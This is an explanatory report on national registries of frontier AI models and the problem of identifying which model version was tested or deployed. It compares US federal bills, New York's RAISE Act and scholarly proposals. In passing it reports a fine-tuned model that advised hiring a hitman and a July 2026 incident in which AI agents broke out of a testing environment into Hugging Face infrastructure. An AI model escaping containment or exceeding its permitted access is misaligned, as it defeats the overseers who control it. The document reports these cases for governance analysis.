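# National Registries of Frontier AI Models and How They Identify a Model

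## Why a registry must be able to tell one model from another

A national registry of frontier AI models is a government record of the most capable AI models, the companies that develop them and the versions those companies release. Lawmakers usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and American proposals tend to set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. In July 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the jurist Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed requiring developers to register such models with a country's government before deploying them there. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) repeats the argument that officials cannot regulate a technology they cannot see, and that most of what they know about frontier models is what the companies have chosen to tell them.

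A registry entry is useful only if people can later match it to a model in use. Suppose a developer called Northlake sells access to a model called Heron. In March, Northlake gives the regulator a safety report on Heron that includes its results on several hundred medical questions. Six weeks later, a hospital reports that Heron recommended ten times the right dose of a blood thinner and that a patient came to harm. Hospital staff know only that the product on their screen was called Heron. During those six weeks, Northlake's engineers replaced the underlying model twice, and the hospital's software supplier had added its own instructions. Northlake calls the changes minor. It may well be right, but it has no record that would convince an outsider, and nobody can show that the model in the report and the model in the hospital were the same.

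If the tested model and the one with the fault were the same, the testers missed the fault and every other customer is exposed to it. If they were different, the test report may be sound, but it describes a model no longer in use, and Northlake released its successor untested.

### What sits behind a product name

The core of a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, the software converts the text into numbers, runs them through a vast number of additions and multiplications determined by the weights, and converts the result back into text. During training, a computer sets the weights by adjusting them through trial and error, over an enormous body of examples, until the outputs improve. Programmers do not write the resulting rules. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a model as "the set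 of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". Read strictly, this means that changing a single number creates a new model. It also gives the word *version* a clear meaning, one fixed set of weights.

Developers often change a model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of material, such as clinical notes. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, like rounding 0.73184 to 0.73, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It occasionally changes the model's answers. Anyone else who has the weights can make these changes too. Suppose Northlake publishes the weights of a small Heron, and a hospital supplier downloads and fine-tunes it. The result is a derivative model, whose behavior comes partly from Northlake's training and partly from the supplier's.

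Even experts cannot reliably tell from a model's weights how a change will affect its behavior. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also advised users who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. One case does not show that most updates affect unrelated behavior, but it is enough to make a developer's assurance that it changed only Heron's coding weak evidence about what Heron will now tell a nurse.

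Users rarely use a model's weights alone. The operator of a service adds system instructions (a standing text that the model receives before the user's question), filters that block certain questions or answers, and tools such as web search. The model and these additions together form an AI system. A deployment is one running instance of a system for particular users. Northlake's public chatbot and the hospital's assistant are two deployments, and they can behave quite differently with identical weights.

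Other companies' software requests Heron by name through an application programming interface (API). Some names always lead to the same version, but others are aliases. Northlake can point the alias "heron-latest" to a new version overnight while still calling the product Heron, and the hospital's software will keep running without anyone there noticing.

| Change | Example | Do different weights answer? |
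|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Northlake trains Heron further on customer complaints | Yes |
| Quantization | Northlake rounds the weights to save on hardware | Yes |
| Alias | Northlake points "heron-latest" at a newer version | Yes |
| Routing | Northlake sends short questions to a smaller Heron | For some questions |
| System instructions | The supplier tells Heron to keep its answers brief | No |
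| Filters | Northlake loosens a block on dosing questions | No |
| Tools | The hospital connects Heron to patient records | No |

Hadfield points out that auditors who test a proprietary model through its API have difficulty telling whether the developer has since modified it, or even which model received a given question.

Legislators have not settled which of these changes should count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. This differs from the discussion draft's definition. If Northlake lets Heron run programs unsupervised, the weights don't change, so Heron is the same model under the draft, but the bill might well require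 a new risk assessment. If Northlake quantizes Heron, it becomes a new model under the draft, but the bill would probably require nothing. The bill also uses the term inconsistently, since its definition of a frontier model lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification". It leaves the criteria to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write them.

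One name can also cover many versions. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a design study that Hadfield co-wrote, uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. GPT-3 was already eight models when it was published, differing in size by up to three orders of magnitude, and by 2024 at least fifty could go under the name. The study proposes letting a registry hold one entry for a model family, a set of related versions. The idea comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which accepts a single registration for medicines that have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose. A new version would need a full submission if it was, say, 20% larger than the biggest so far, or came out long enough after the family's first registration. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. This reduces paperwork and is sensible for many purposes. But developers choose version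 names, and unless something ties a name to a particular set of weights, a registrar who has the name "Heron 3.2" is not much better placed than the hospital to tell which model it refers to.

### Registration, licensing and their neighbours

Hadfield uses "registration" to mean a legal duty to make a person, company, property or type of product known to a government agency as a condition of taking part in the market. Under the 2023 proposal, a developer would disclose facts about the model, its training and its known risks, and would not have to pass any test first. Licensing requires permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw. McKernon and colleagues want governments to keep registration and licensing separate, mainly because they judged in 2024 that AI safety evaluations were too immature to base licences on, so licensing would have written into law requirements whose effects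 nobody understood.

European chemicals law combines registration with licensing. As McKernon and colleagues describe it, suppliers must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and they need a separate authorization for substances of high concern. The term "registration" can be misleading, however. American pesticide makers "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency evaluates each product and can reject it, so this registration is effectively a licence. Hadfield's own scheme goes partway toward licensing. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, so officials could halt a model quickly by suspending its registration. Northlake would need no permission to start selling Heron but could later lose the right to sell it.

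A public transparency report serves a different purpose from a registry. Hadfield wants disclosures to the registry to stay confidential, because they are meant to show the state what developers are building, and separate rules can govern what the public sees. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a report on their own websites whenever they deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers would separately file a statement with the Under Secretary. The bill lists eleven items for the public report, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and risk assessment results. It also calls for a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about the model. None of the eleven items is an identifier for the weights, so a reader of Northlake's report could learn a lot about its Heron model but would have no way to establish whether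 a particular model was Heron.

Software engineers also use "model registry" to mean a company's internal catalogue of its models, which notes which version is running where. Northlake's catalogue, if its engineers keep it properly, holds most of what the regulator needs to reconstruct those six weeks. One benefit of registration, according to Hadfield, is that it would push companies to keep such records. But Northlake controls its catalogue and can correct or delete a line after the hospital complains. A national entry puts some of the same facts, with a date, where the developer cannot quietly revise them.

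### Three questions for a registry

What an everyday registry records depends on its purpose. A company register lists a company's legal name, its address and an agent who accepts legal papers on its behalf, so an unpaid supplier can sue the company without tracking down its shareholders. A vehicle identification number is a 17-character code that the manufacturer stamps on the car itself. Police can use it to recognize a stolen car that has been repainted, a manufacturer can recall every car in a range of numbers, and a buyer can look up past crashes.

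The car is the closer comparison for AI models, but it differs in an important way. A car's chassis number stays with it through a new engine and new tyres, and a mechanic can inspect the brakes if anyone doubts them. Anyone who holds a model's weight file can copy it perfectly, and can alter it without leaving a visible mark, so a number that Northlake types into a form does not stay with the model the way a chassis number stays with a car. The identifier has to come from the model itself, either from the file or from the way the model answers. For someone who can get at the file, a hash (a short string computed from its contents) will serve.

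Anyone who consults a model registry for a serious purpose is likely to ask who is responsible for the model, whether it is the same model that was tested, and whether it has changed since then.

A model registry, like a company register, should show who is responsible, and a legal name with a working contact is most of what is needed. Northlake is responsible for the Heron model it hosts, but responsibility is harder to establish for derivatives. If the dose came from the version that the supplier fine-tuned, the law might hold the supplier responsible, or Northlake, or both, and a court could not begin to decide without a record that the supplier's version was derived from Heron.

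To tell whether a hospital is using the model that was tested, the regulator has to compare the two. It needs a record, made by the testers at the time, of the version and settings they used, and a way to get the same information from the service in the hospital. In the Heron case it has neither. Even an exact match between the weights would answer only part of the question, because the testers never saw the supplier's instructions.

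The question *Has it changed since?* is about a model's history, and a check made today can get that history badly wrong. If Northlake, alarmed by the hospital's report, restored the March version the next morning, an inspector arriving that afternoon would find the hospital running exactly the model in the safety report. The finding would be correct but useless, because the harm happened while a different version was running. Only a dated record of versions would show that. Recording a change doesn't have to imply that it is suspect. Most updates are repairs or improvements, and logging them lets someone decide whether the old test results still apply.

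McKernon and colleagues would like officials to be able to trace incidents back to registered models and identify the ones that break a rule. Neither is possible if fifty versions share one entry. One entry per family, describing its strongest member, is enough only if the registry's main use is the one Hadfield stresses, giving government experts a view across the whole field. But McKernon and colleagues are also right that a full submission for every iteration would overwhelm developers and registrars. The solution is probably to separate identifying a version from describing it. Northlake could automatically send a short identifier for every version it puts into service, with almost no effort, and submit the long disclosure only for versions that differ enough to need one.

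### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have so far recorded different things. China requires providers to file algorithms and generative AI services. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems and separate notices about the most capable general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act registers developers.

The United States appears to have no federal registry of models. Hadfield found no registration regime there specific to AI, only the ordinary registration of businesses and of products, such as medical devices, that may contain AI. The FRONTIER Act would not create a registry of models. Its registration clause covers large developers, who would file their names, addresses, principal owners and contacts. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the public list a registry, but it is a list of companies. LegiScan's bill-tracking page,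 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated the bill's referral to committee to 23 July and showed no later action as of September. A U.S. Senate proposal has a subtitle on registering foreign developers of AI systems, with a public registry, but it too would register developers rather than models.

The federal government's existing arrangements are voluntary. It asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, under an order described in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing such models but did not publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In early December six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, accepted dates for a set of safety pledges. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors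 to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five: an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, then minimum internal standards and a board-level review by the end of January. The list does not include a registry or require a company to give the government a record of which version its auditor examined.

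## What proposed national registries would record

Hadfield wrote or co-wrote the three texts that describe a national model registry most fully: the 2023 commentary, the 2024 design study and her own 2026 article. They differ in how much developers would have to record, and none covers in much detail how an official would later identify a particular model.

### From a commentary to a design

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register models near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Developers would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office. In the United States, that office could sit in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and existing export control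 law might let it start work before Congress acted. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose its registration, and would then lose its customers because using an unregistered model would be illegal.

The weights and the training data would stay with the developer. This seems the right choice, because the government would not have to guard some of the most valuable files in the industry. But the office would have only a description of Heron, with no copy to compare anything with. This hardly mattered in 2023, because Hadfield and colleagues wanted to find out who was training the largest models and whether anyone's use of them might break export or weapons laws, and a description is enough for that.

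McKernon and colleagues developed the commentary's proposal into a design that specifies fields, margins of error and thresholds for entry. Under their design, a developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. They concede that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if someone steals the weights. But they think filings made during training would be unreliable, because the developer does not yet know the model's capabilities, and would include many models that are never released.

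Hadfield's 2026 article bases its case for a registry on *legibility*, a term from the scholar James Scott. A state can tax land only once its officials have mapped the plots and recorded who owes tax on each, and the Qin dynasty in China made people legible by imposing legal surnames from the fourth century BCE. By her account, AI was legible enough before ChatGPT because it reached people through businesses that regulators already knew. General-purpose models are not, because they have no fixed use, nobody can predict their behavior from how they were built, and the companies keep their methods secret. Safety officials can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, but they can't do the same to a proprietary model. They must choose between experts who disagree about whether AI threatens human existence. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are sure that it does, while Yann LeCun, who shared the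 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks the worry is ridiculous. Hadfield wants the registry to give the state its own evidence, so she sets the threshold for registration at the point where the state's knowledge runs out, rather than where models become dangerous.

This is a good argument for making developers disclose, but it is weaker on what officials would see. They would still be reading what developers choose to write, although with penalties for fraud. Her historical examples also go further than her proposal, since surnames and maps of plots let an official tell one person or field from another. The disclosures she lists (compute, parameters, the amount and sources of training data, test results, known capabilities and risks) describe a model. They would help the state understand AI much better, but it might still be unable to tell which model it was looking at.

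### Fields that identify and fields that inform

The 2024 list of fields is the most detailed, so it is the best one to test. A field supports a later check if an inspector who has the model's file, or can query the running service, could compare the model with the registry entry and detect a mismatch.

| Field | What the developer would file | Use in a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Legal and trade names, registration or tax number, address, emergency contact | Identifies the company, not the model |
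| Family name | The family's trade name | Only leads to the entry |
| Version name | A unique name for each version | Weak, because the developer assigns the name |
| Market status | On sale or withdrawn, with the deployment date | Supports a check on dates |
| Openness | License, and whether users can get the weights, data or code | Easy to confirm, but many models share the same answer |
| Parameters | Total, within 10%, and the average number active in use | Can rule a model out |
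| Training compute | Total operations, including later training, within 10% | Only informs |
| Training data | Number of tokens, within 5%, and types of data | Only informs |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, kinds of input | Can rule a model out |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider | Only informs |
| Security | Measures protecting weights, data and code | Only informs |
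| Evaluations | Methods, scores and, where possible, individual results | Supports a check if tied to a version |
| Uses | A few sentences on purpose, with links to documentation | Only informs |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators, and what triggers a response | Only informs |

The reported parameter count would be a weak identifier, even though anyone who holds the weight file can count the parameters, because McKernon and colleagues allow a margin of error in the report. If Northlake reports 400 billion parameters for Heron, the true figure could be anything from about 364 billion to 444 billion. They allow the margin because of uncertainty in measurement. That makes sense for the number of active parameters, because some models use only a fraction of their weights on each word and the developer has to average over many inputs. But a developer can count the total exactly. Even an exact count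 would miss the most common change, ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters without adding any. If Northlake only fine-tuned Heron during the six weeks before the hospital's complaint, every version would have the same count.

An inspector cannot determine a model's training compute or training data from the finished file and would need Northlake's training logs. Here too, the permitted error can hide important changes. Suppose Northlake trained Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations and then fine-tuned it on clinical notes with 10^23. The fine-tuning adds 0.05% to the total, and the permitted error is 200 times larger.

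McKernon and colleagues want the architecture entry to include enough detail for an expert to distinguish the model from "similar models with different performance or functions". No other field has anything like a test of identity. This test would probably separate Heron from a rival's model but would do little to separate one Heron from the next, because successive versions often share the same design.

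The field for answers to individual test questions may be the most useful one for a later check, although its designers meant it for something else. They suggest requesting these answers with the other evaluation results, where the developer can provide them. If the registry held Heron's answers to several hundred medical questions from March, an inspector could put the same questions to the hospital's assistant and compare. The comparison needs care because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and the supplier's instructions also affect the answers. The inspector would still learn more from it than from any of the counts. The comparison works only if the entry records which version the developer tested and with what settings.

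None of the fields is a hash of the model's weights. The design relies instead on the version name and on an identifier that the registry would issue for each registered model, perhaps with a digital certificate that the developer could show to customers. McKernon and colleagues compare this to the certificates behind the padlock in a web browser. A browser trusts a website's certificate because the site's server proves that it holds the matching secret key. Nothing in the registry design ties an identifier to a set of weights in this way, so Northlake could replace Heron with another model and continue to display the same valid identifier. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to collect only what governance requires, and a hash would meet that standard more easily than most of the items on their list.

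### Which models would have to register

Under the example thresholds in the 2024 design, a developer would register a model that met any one of four conditions:

- training with at least 10^26 operations;
- training on at least 10^14 tokens (the words or fragments of words that a model processes);
- at least 10^12 active parameters in use;
- training with at least 10^23 operations, if the model learned mainly from material on a high-risk field or has shown that it makes harm there easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and the ability to copy or improve itself without human help.

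McKernon and colleagues chose the thresholds to exclude every model deployed before 2024 and include the next generation. The most compute they found for an existing model was an estimated 10^25 operations, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the most data was 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, for Meta's Llama 3.1.

The compute threshold has not lasted well. In December 2026 Anthropic stated, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A registry based on compute alone would have missed those models. McKernon and colleagues had said that officials would have to keep revising the thresholds, citing estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. That rate implies an eightfold to tenfold drop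 in the 27 months after they published, so a model equal to one that needed 10^26 operations in September 2024 might now need about 10^25.

The data and size conditions would not reliably fill the gap. Engineers often estimate training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, so a model that barely met both conditions would need about 6 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations could meet the data condition only if it had fewer than about 170 billion active parameters, and the size condition only if it trained on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens. Such models are possible, but a developer could easily build a very capable model that meets neither condition.

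The high-risk condition would do better. It applies at a thousandth of the main compute threshold and covers general-purpose models that demonstrably help with tasks such as cyberattacks. Frontier models now do this, so the condition would probably cover most of them. But it depends on someone testing the model and reporting the result, and McKernon and colleagues judged the tests of 2024 too poor to base a threshold on. They used compute because developers can measure it easily.

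The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would decide whether a model counts by compute alone, with the threshold again at 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of gains in efficiency, but could only raise it. Because of those gains, the threshold would need to fall to keep covering the same capabilities. Suppose Northlake trained one Heron model with 3 × 10^26 operations and nine later ones, some of them more capable, with 8 × 10^25 each. If it met the revenue and spending tests, it would register as a large developer but publish a report on only one of the ten models. Someone who found no entry for one of the other nine could not tell whether Northlake had evaded the law or trained the model with compute below the threshold.

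### What the American proposals of 2026 would add

None of the federal proposals would create an entry for each model version. The FRONTIER Act has the most detail on individual models. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. In August a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

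If the bill did pass, the government would acquire something close to a model registry, though not under that name. Developers would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted report on each new or substantially modified model. They could black out trade secrets in the public version, but would have to keep the deleted material for at least five years. The bill does not require an identifier for the weights, but Congress would not need to amend it to add one. The Under Secretary could set the format of the reports by regulation, and could presumably use that power to require a hash.

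The bill's emergency powers would depend heavily on such an identifier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and unless the order provided otherwise, it would extend to any model made by fine-tuning, quantizing, pruning or merging the original. It would also cover models that developers later trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million each, with each day counted separately, and willful offenders could face up to ten years in prison. Suppose the Secretary suspended Heron, and a company with notice of the order served a model made from Heron's weights under another name. To prove a violation, prosecutors would first have to establish exactly which weights the order covered, and the developer's filings would not identify them.

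The FRONTIER Act might also prevent states from filling the gap. It would bar them from placing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, including disclosure of a model's characteristics to manage catastrophic risk. A state would therefore probably be unable to create its own register of frontier models with hashes.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, goes further on testing but not on identifying models. A federal regulator would publish a catalogue of companies' safety frameworks, and federal teams would test the models. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had taken over their research, and would report any major change within four business days. The blueprint treats internal use as deployment, on the grounds that models can reach dangerous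 capabilities before any public release. That would close a gap in the 2024 design, under which Northlake could run an unreleased Heron inside the company indefinitely without registering it. ARI also wants the regulator to adjust the 10^26 threshold as it becomes less informative and eventually to define frontier models by capability. The blueprint includes no list of models, so a federal team returning after six months would need its own way to tell whether it was testing the same one.

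The White House's voluntary framework is unpublished, so what it records about a model is not publicly known. ARI writes that the administration is regularly holding back releases on unspecified criteria. If so, officials are already making decisions about particular models, and outsiders cannot see how they identify them.

Elsewhere, most government registers cover systems other than frontier models. The 2024 survey by McKernon and colleagues lists the Chinese and EU systems, along with city registers in New York, Amsterdam and Helsinki of the algorithms that public agencies use. Hadfield's 2026 survey mentions only one foreign regime, China's, and neither survey names a country that has passed a law creating a register of frontier models by version. The United States came fairly close with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which called for developers to tell the government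 about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including who owned and protected the weights and what adversarial testing had found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Burden, leaks and the road to licensing

Some developers will object to the paperwork. McKernon and colleagues reply that their registry would mostly collect information developers already have, and would let related versions share an entry. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. The objection is weak for the largest developers, because a company that spends a billion dollars on AI can handle the paperwork. Such a company might fairly complain, though, about having to measure average active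 parameters, which McKernon and colleagues admit few people have studied.

The objection is stronger for small firms that modify other companies' models. The bill's compute total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes a downloaded Heron trained with more than 10^26 operations could arguably become a frontier developer, and frontier developers of any size must publish a report. Franklin's assurance does not clearly cover that supplier. If lawmakers want to know about derivatives, they could ask for the parent model's name and an identifier, and leave the rest of the reporting to the original developer.

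Leaks are a more serious concern, and McKernon and colleagues supply some of the best evidence of the risk. They cite the 2015 breach at the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, which exposed 22.1 million records, and a break-in by a nun and two pacifists, who spent several hours inside a facility holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. They propose that a registry not collect data center locations or architectural details that would let a rival copy the model, and that only approved officials see most of the rest. Hadfield points out that tax authorities already handle commercial secrets without publishing them.

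The tax comparison works for trade secrets but not for evaluation results. The 2024 design suggests that developers report successful attempts to get around a model's safety measures. A database of working attacks on every leading model would be very useful to a hostile intelligence service, even if it left out the weights. A thief would gain very little from an entry that held only a company name, a version identifier and some dates. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to keep the two kinds of information apart, and a legislature could collect the identifying information without collecting the sensitive kind.

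Critics also fear that registration would lead to licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that they want a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing systems, limits on access to the most powerful models, and mandatory off-switches among a registry's benefits. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundational step for policymakers who see a need for licenses. A registry would make licensing easier, as the critics say, and the proposers have been open about this.

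Blocking a registry would not necessarily block licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, without first using a registry to find out whether testing was needed. If ARI is right about the White House, officials are already holding back models without a statute or registry. The risk of a registry becoming a licensing system depends more on the grounds for removing an entry. A law that let officials refuse or cancel registration only for missing or false information would keep registration distinct from a license, but it would rule out Hadfield's idea of halting a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

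## Registering developers, models, systems or deployments

Lawmakers who want a registry have to decide whether each entry covers a developer, a model version, an AI system built on a model, or a deployment of a system. A single complaint can involve all four.

Suppose Northlake sells access to Heron 3 through its own API and also publishes the weights. A bank downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model on transcripts of its customer calls, and uses the result to answer questions about mortgages. A start-up quantizes the same weights and sells access under its own brand. The bank's assistant then wrongly tells several hundred customers that they can repay their mortgages early without a fee. A regulator has to find out whether the fault began with Northlake and whether the start-up's customers are getting the same answer.

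| Unit | What one entry covers | What triggers a new entry | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company and all its models | Another company meets the legal definition | Whom to contact about a model | Which model was at fault |
| Model version | One fixed set of weights, wherever it runs | Any change to the weights | Whether two services run the same model | Who runs it, and with what instructions |
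| System | A model with its instructions, filters and tools | A change to any of these | Whether testers examined what customers use | Whether other systems share the fault |
| Deployment | One running instance for particular users | A new operator or group of users | What answered these users on a given day | Where the fault came from |

A register of developers would have one entry in this case, for Northlake. The regulator could call Northlake that afternoon, but Northlake has never seen the bank's version and may not know it exists. The entry would be the same if Northlake had replaced Heron 3 a week earlier.

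A register of model versions would hold three entries, because fine-tuning and quantization both change the weights. It could show that Northlake's tests covered Heron 3 but not the bank's version. Fine-tuning the bank's model again every month would add twelve entries a year. None of these entries would help if the fault lay outside the weights, for instance if the bank's staff had told the assistant to reassure customers about fees.

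A system entry would include that instruction, the filters and the connection to the bank's mortgage records. It is the closest match to what customers use, and China files generative AI at roughly this level, by service. But systems change more often than models do, since an employee can rewrite the instructions within hours. An entry for the bank's assistant would also give the regulator no reason to look at the start-up, which sells the model with little added and leaves its customers to build the systems.

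Only a deployment entry records what was answering customers in a given place on a given day. If the bank runs its assistant on its website and in its branches, and updates the website first, it has two entries with different dates for the same change. Those entries would help the regulator work out which customers to write to, but not whether the bad answers came from Northlake's training, the bank's training or the bank's instructions.

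### New York's register of companies

New York registers developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The law firm Davis Polk says the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Section 1428 of the General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the Act. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

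Northlake's statement would give its legal name and any other names it trades under, the addresses of its head office and New York offices, and three contacts. If Northlake is privately held, the statement would also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company names only holders of 50% or more, and often has none.

The list doesn't include any models. Northlake must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the details change materially or the frontier model changes owner. The ownership condition is odd because the statement doesn't identify Northlake's models. If Northlake sold Heron 3 to a competitor, it would have to file again, but an official comparing the old and new statements could not tell from them which model had been sold.

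New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, to register. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), runs the portal and will publish a list of the companies that file, without their contact details. It can fine a company that fails to file $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to publish or submit a required document, and up to $3 million for later ones. On 17 November she announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates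 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

DIGIT may be able to add models to the register on its own. Under section 1428 the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could require developers to list their models on the form, perhaps with a hash for each. A developer might object that a section about ownership and contacts doesn't give DIGIT that power.

A separate provision of the Act covers models. The amending bill, S8828, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, forms of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. These items do not include the model's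 name, although a report would almost certainly give it. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

These reports are closer to a register of models than the register itself is, but each developer publishes them on its own website and decides when a new one is required. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company determines that a modification is substantial. Northlake could treat a month of fine-tuning as minor, and an official who disagreed would have to start from Northlake's own criteria. The Act also defines deploying as making a model available to outsiders, so Northlake would publish no report on Heron 4 until release, even though it would have to be registered while the model was still in training.

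California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the same kind of report but no registration. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's Act and also ties reports to new or substantially modified models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, so the unit is again the developer. But to confirm that Northlake reported on every substantially modified Heron, an auditor needs a list of Herons and will probably have to get it from Northlake.

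### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses, partly because training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. For example, a foreign government could steal a training method that a developer guarded badly, or an employee could sabotage the developer's safety systems. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. They imagine a developer with a very capable autonomous agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some. An official reading a separate registry entry for each model would have no reason to connect them.

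Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than medicine, and that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring. Regulators assess each drug separately, partly because almost nothing the manufacturer does after shipping a drug can make it more dangerous. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and they also expect lawmakers without technical training to follow changes in those firms more easily than changes in models. Their sample definition covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

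Developers are the right parties to supervise. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A register of released products would probably have contained nothing about that environment.

But after something goes wrong, much of a regulator's work concerns a particular model. An evaluation measures one version with particular settings, so a safety score for "Northlake" would mean very little once the company had two models. If the state's records name only Northlake, officials who want to recall the faulty Heron must either stop everything the company sells or rely on Northlake to say which version to withdraw.

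RAISE Act 2.0, the proposed successor to New York's law, would make this more pressing. Introduced by two legislators at the end of October, it would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have released nothing. It would let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training, and that limit would apply to the company. It would also let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. The court's order would have to specify the model, as would a federal suspension under the FRONTIER Act.

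The comparison with medicines also supports registering models. Drug makers print a batch number on the box even though the pills inside stay the same, and there is more need to record which version each customer had if a product can change after the sale. In finance, shares and bonds carry a 12-character code, the ISIN, and a separate code identifies the company that issued them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a regime aimed at the company might include some requirements focused on models. Consistent with their argument, a legislature could use a company's spending to decide whether it must register, and then ask it for a record of every version.

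### Counting AIs that can be copied

A company is fairly easy to count because it has a date of incorporation and cannot exist as a thousand separate companies at once. *How to Count AIs*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, examines liability for harm caused by AIs, which lack these properties. A court first has to identify the AI that caused the harm, and this is hard because AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and work in swarms. Even now, what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models.

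The article distinguishes thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity ties each of an AI's actions to the person or company behind it. Thick identity sorts the agents themselves into separate, lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can influence their behavior directly where their owners cannot fully control them.

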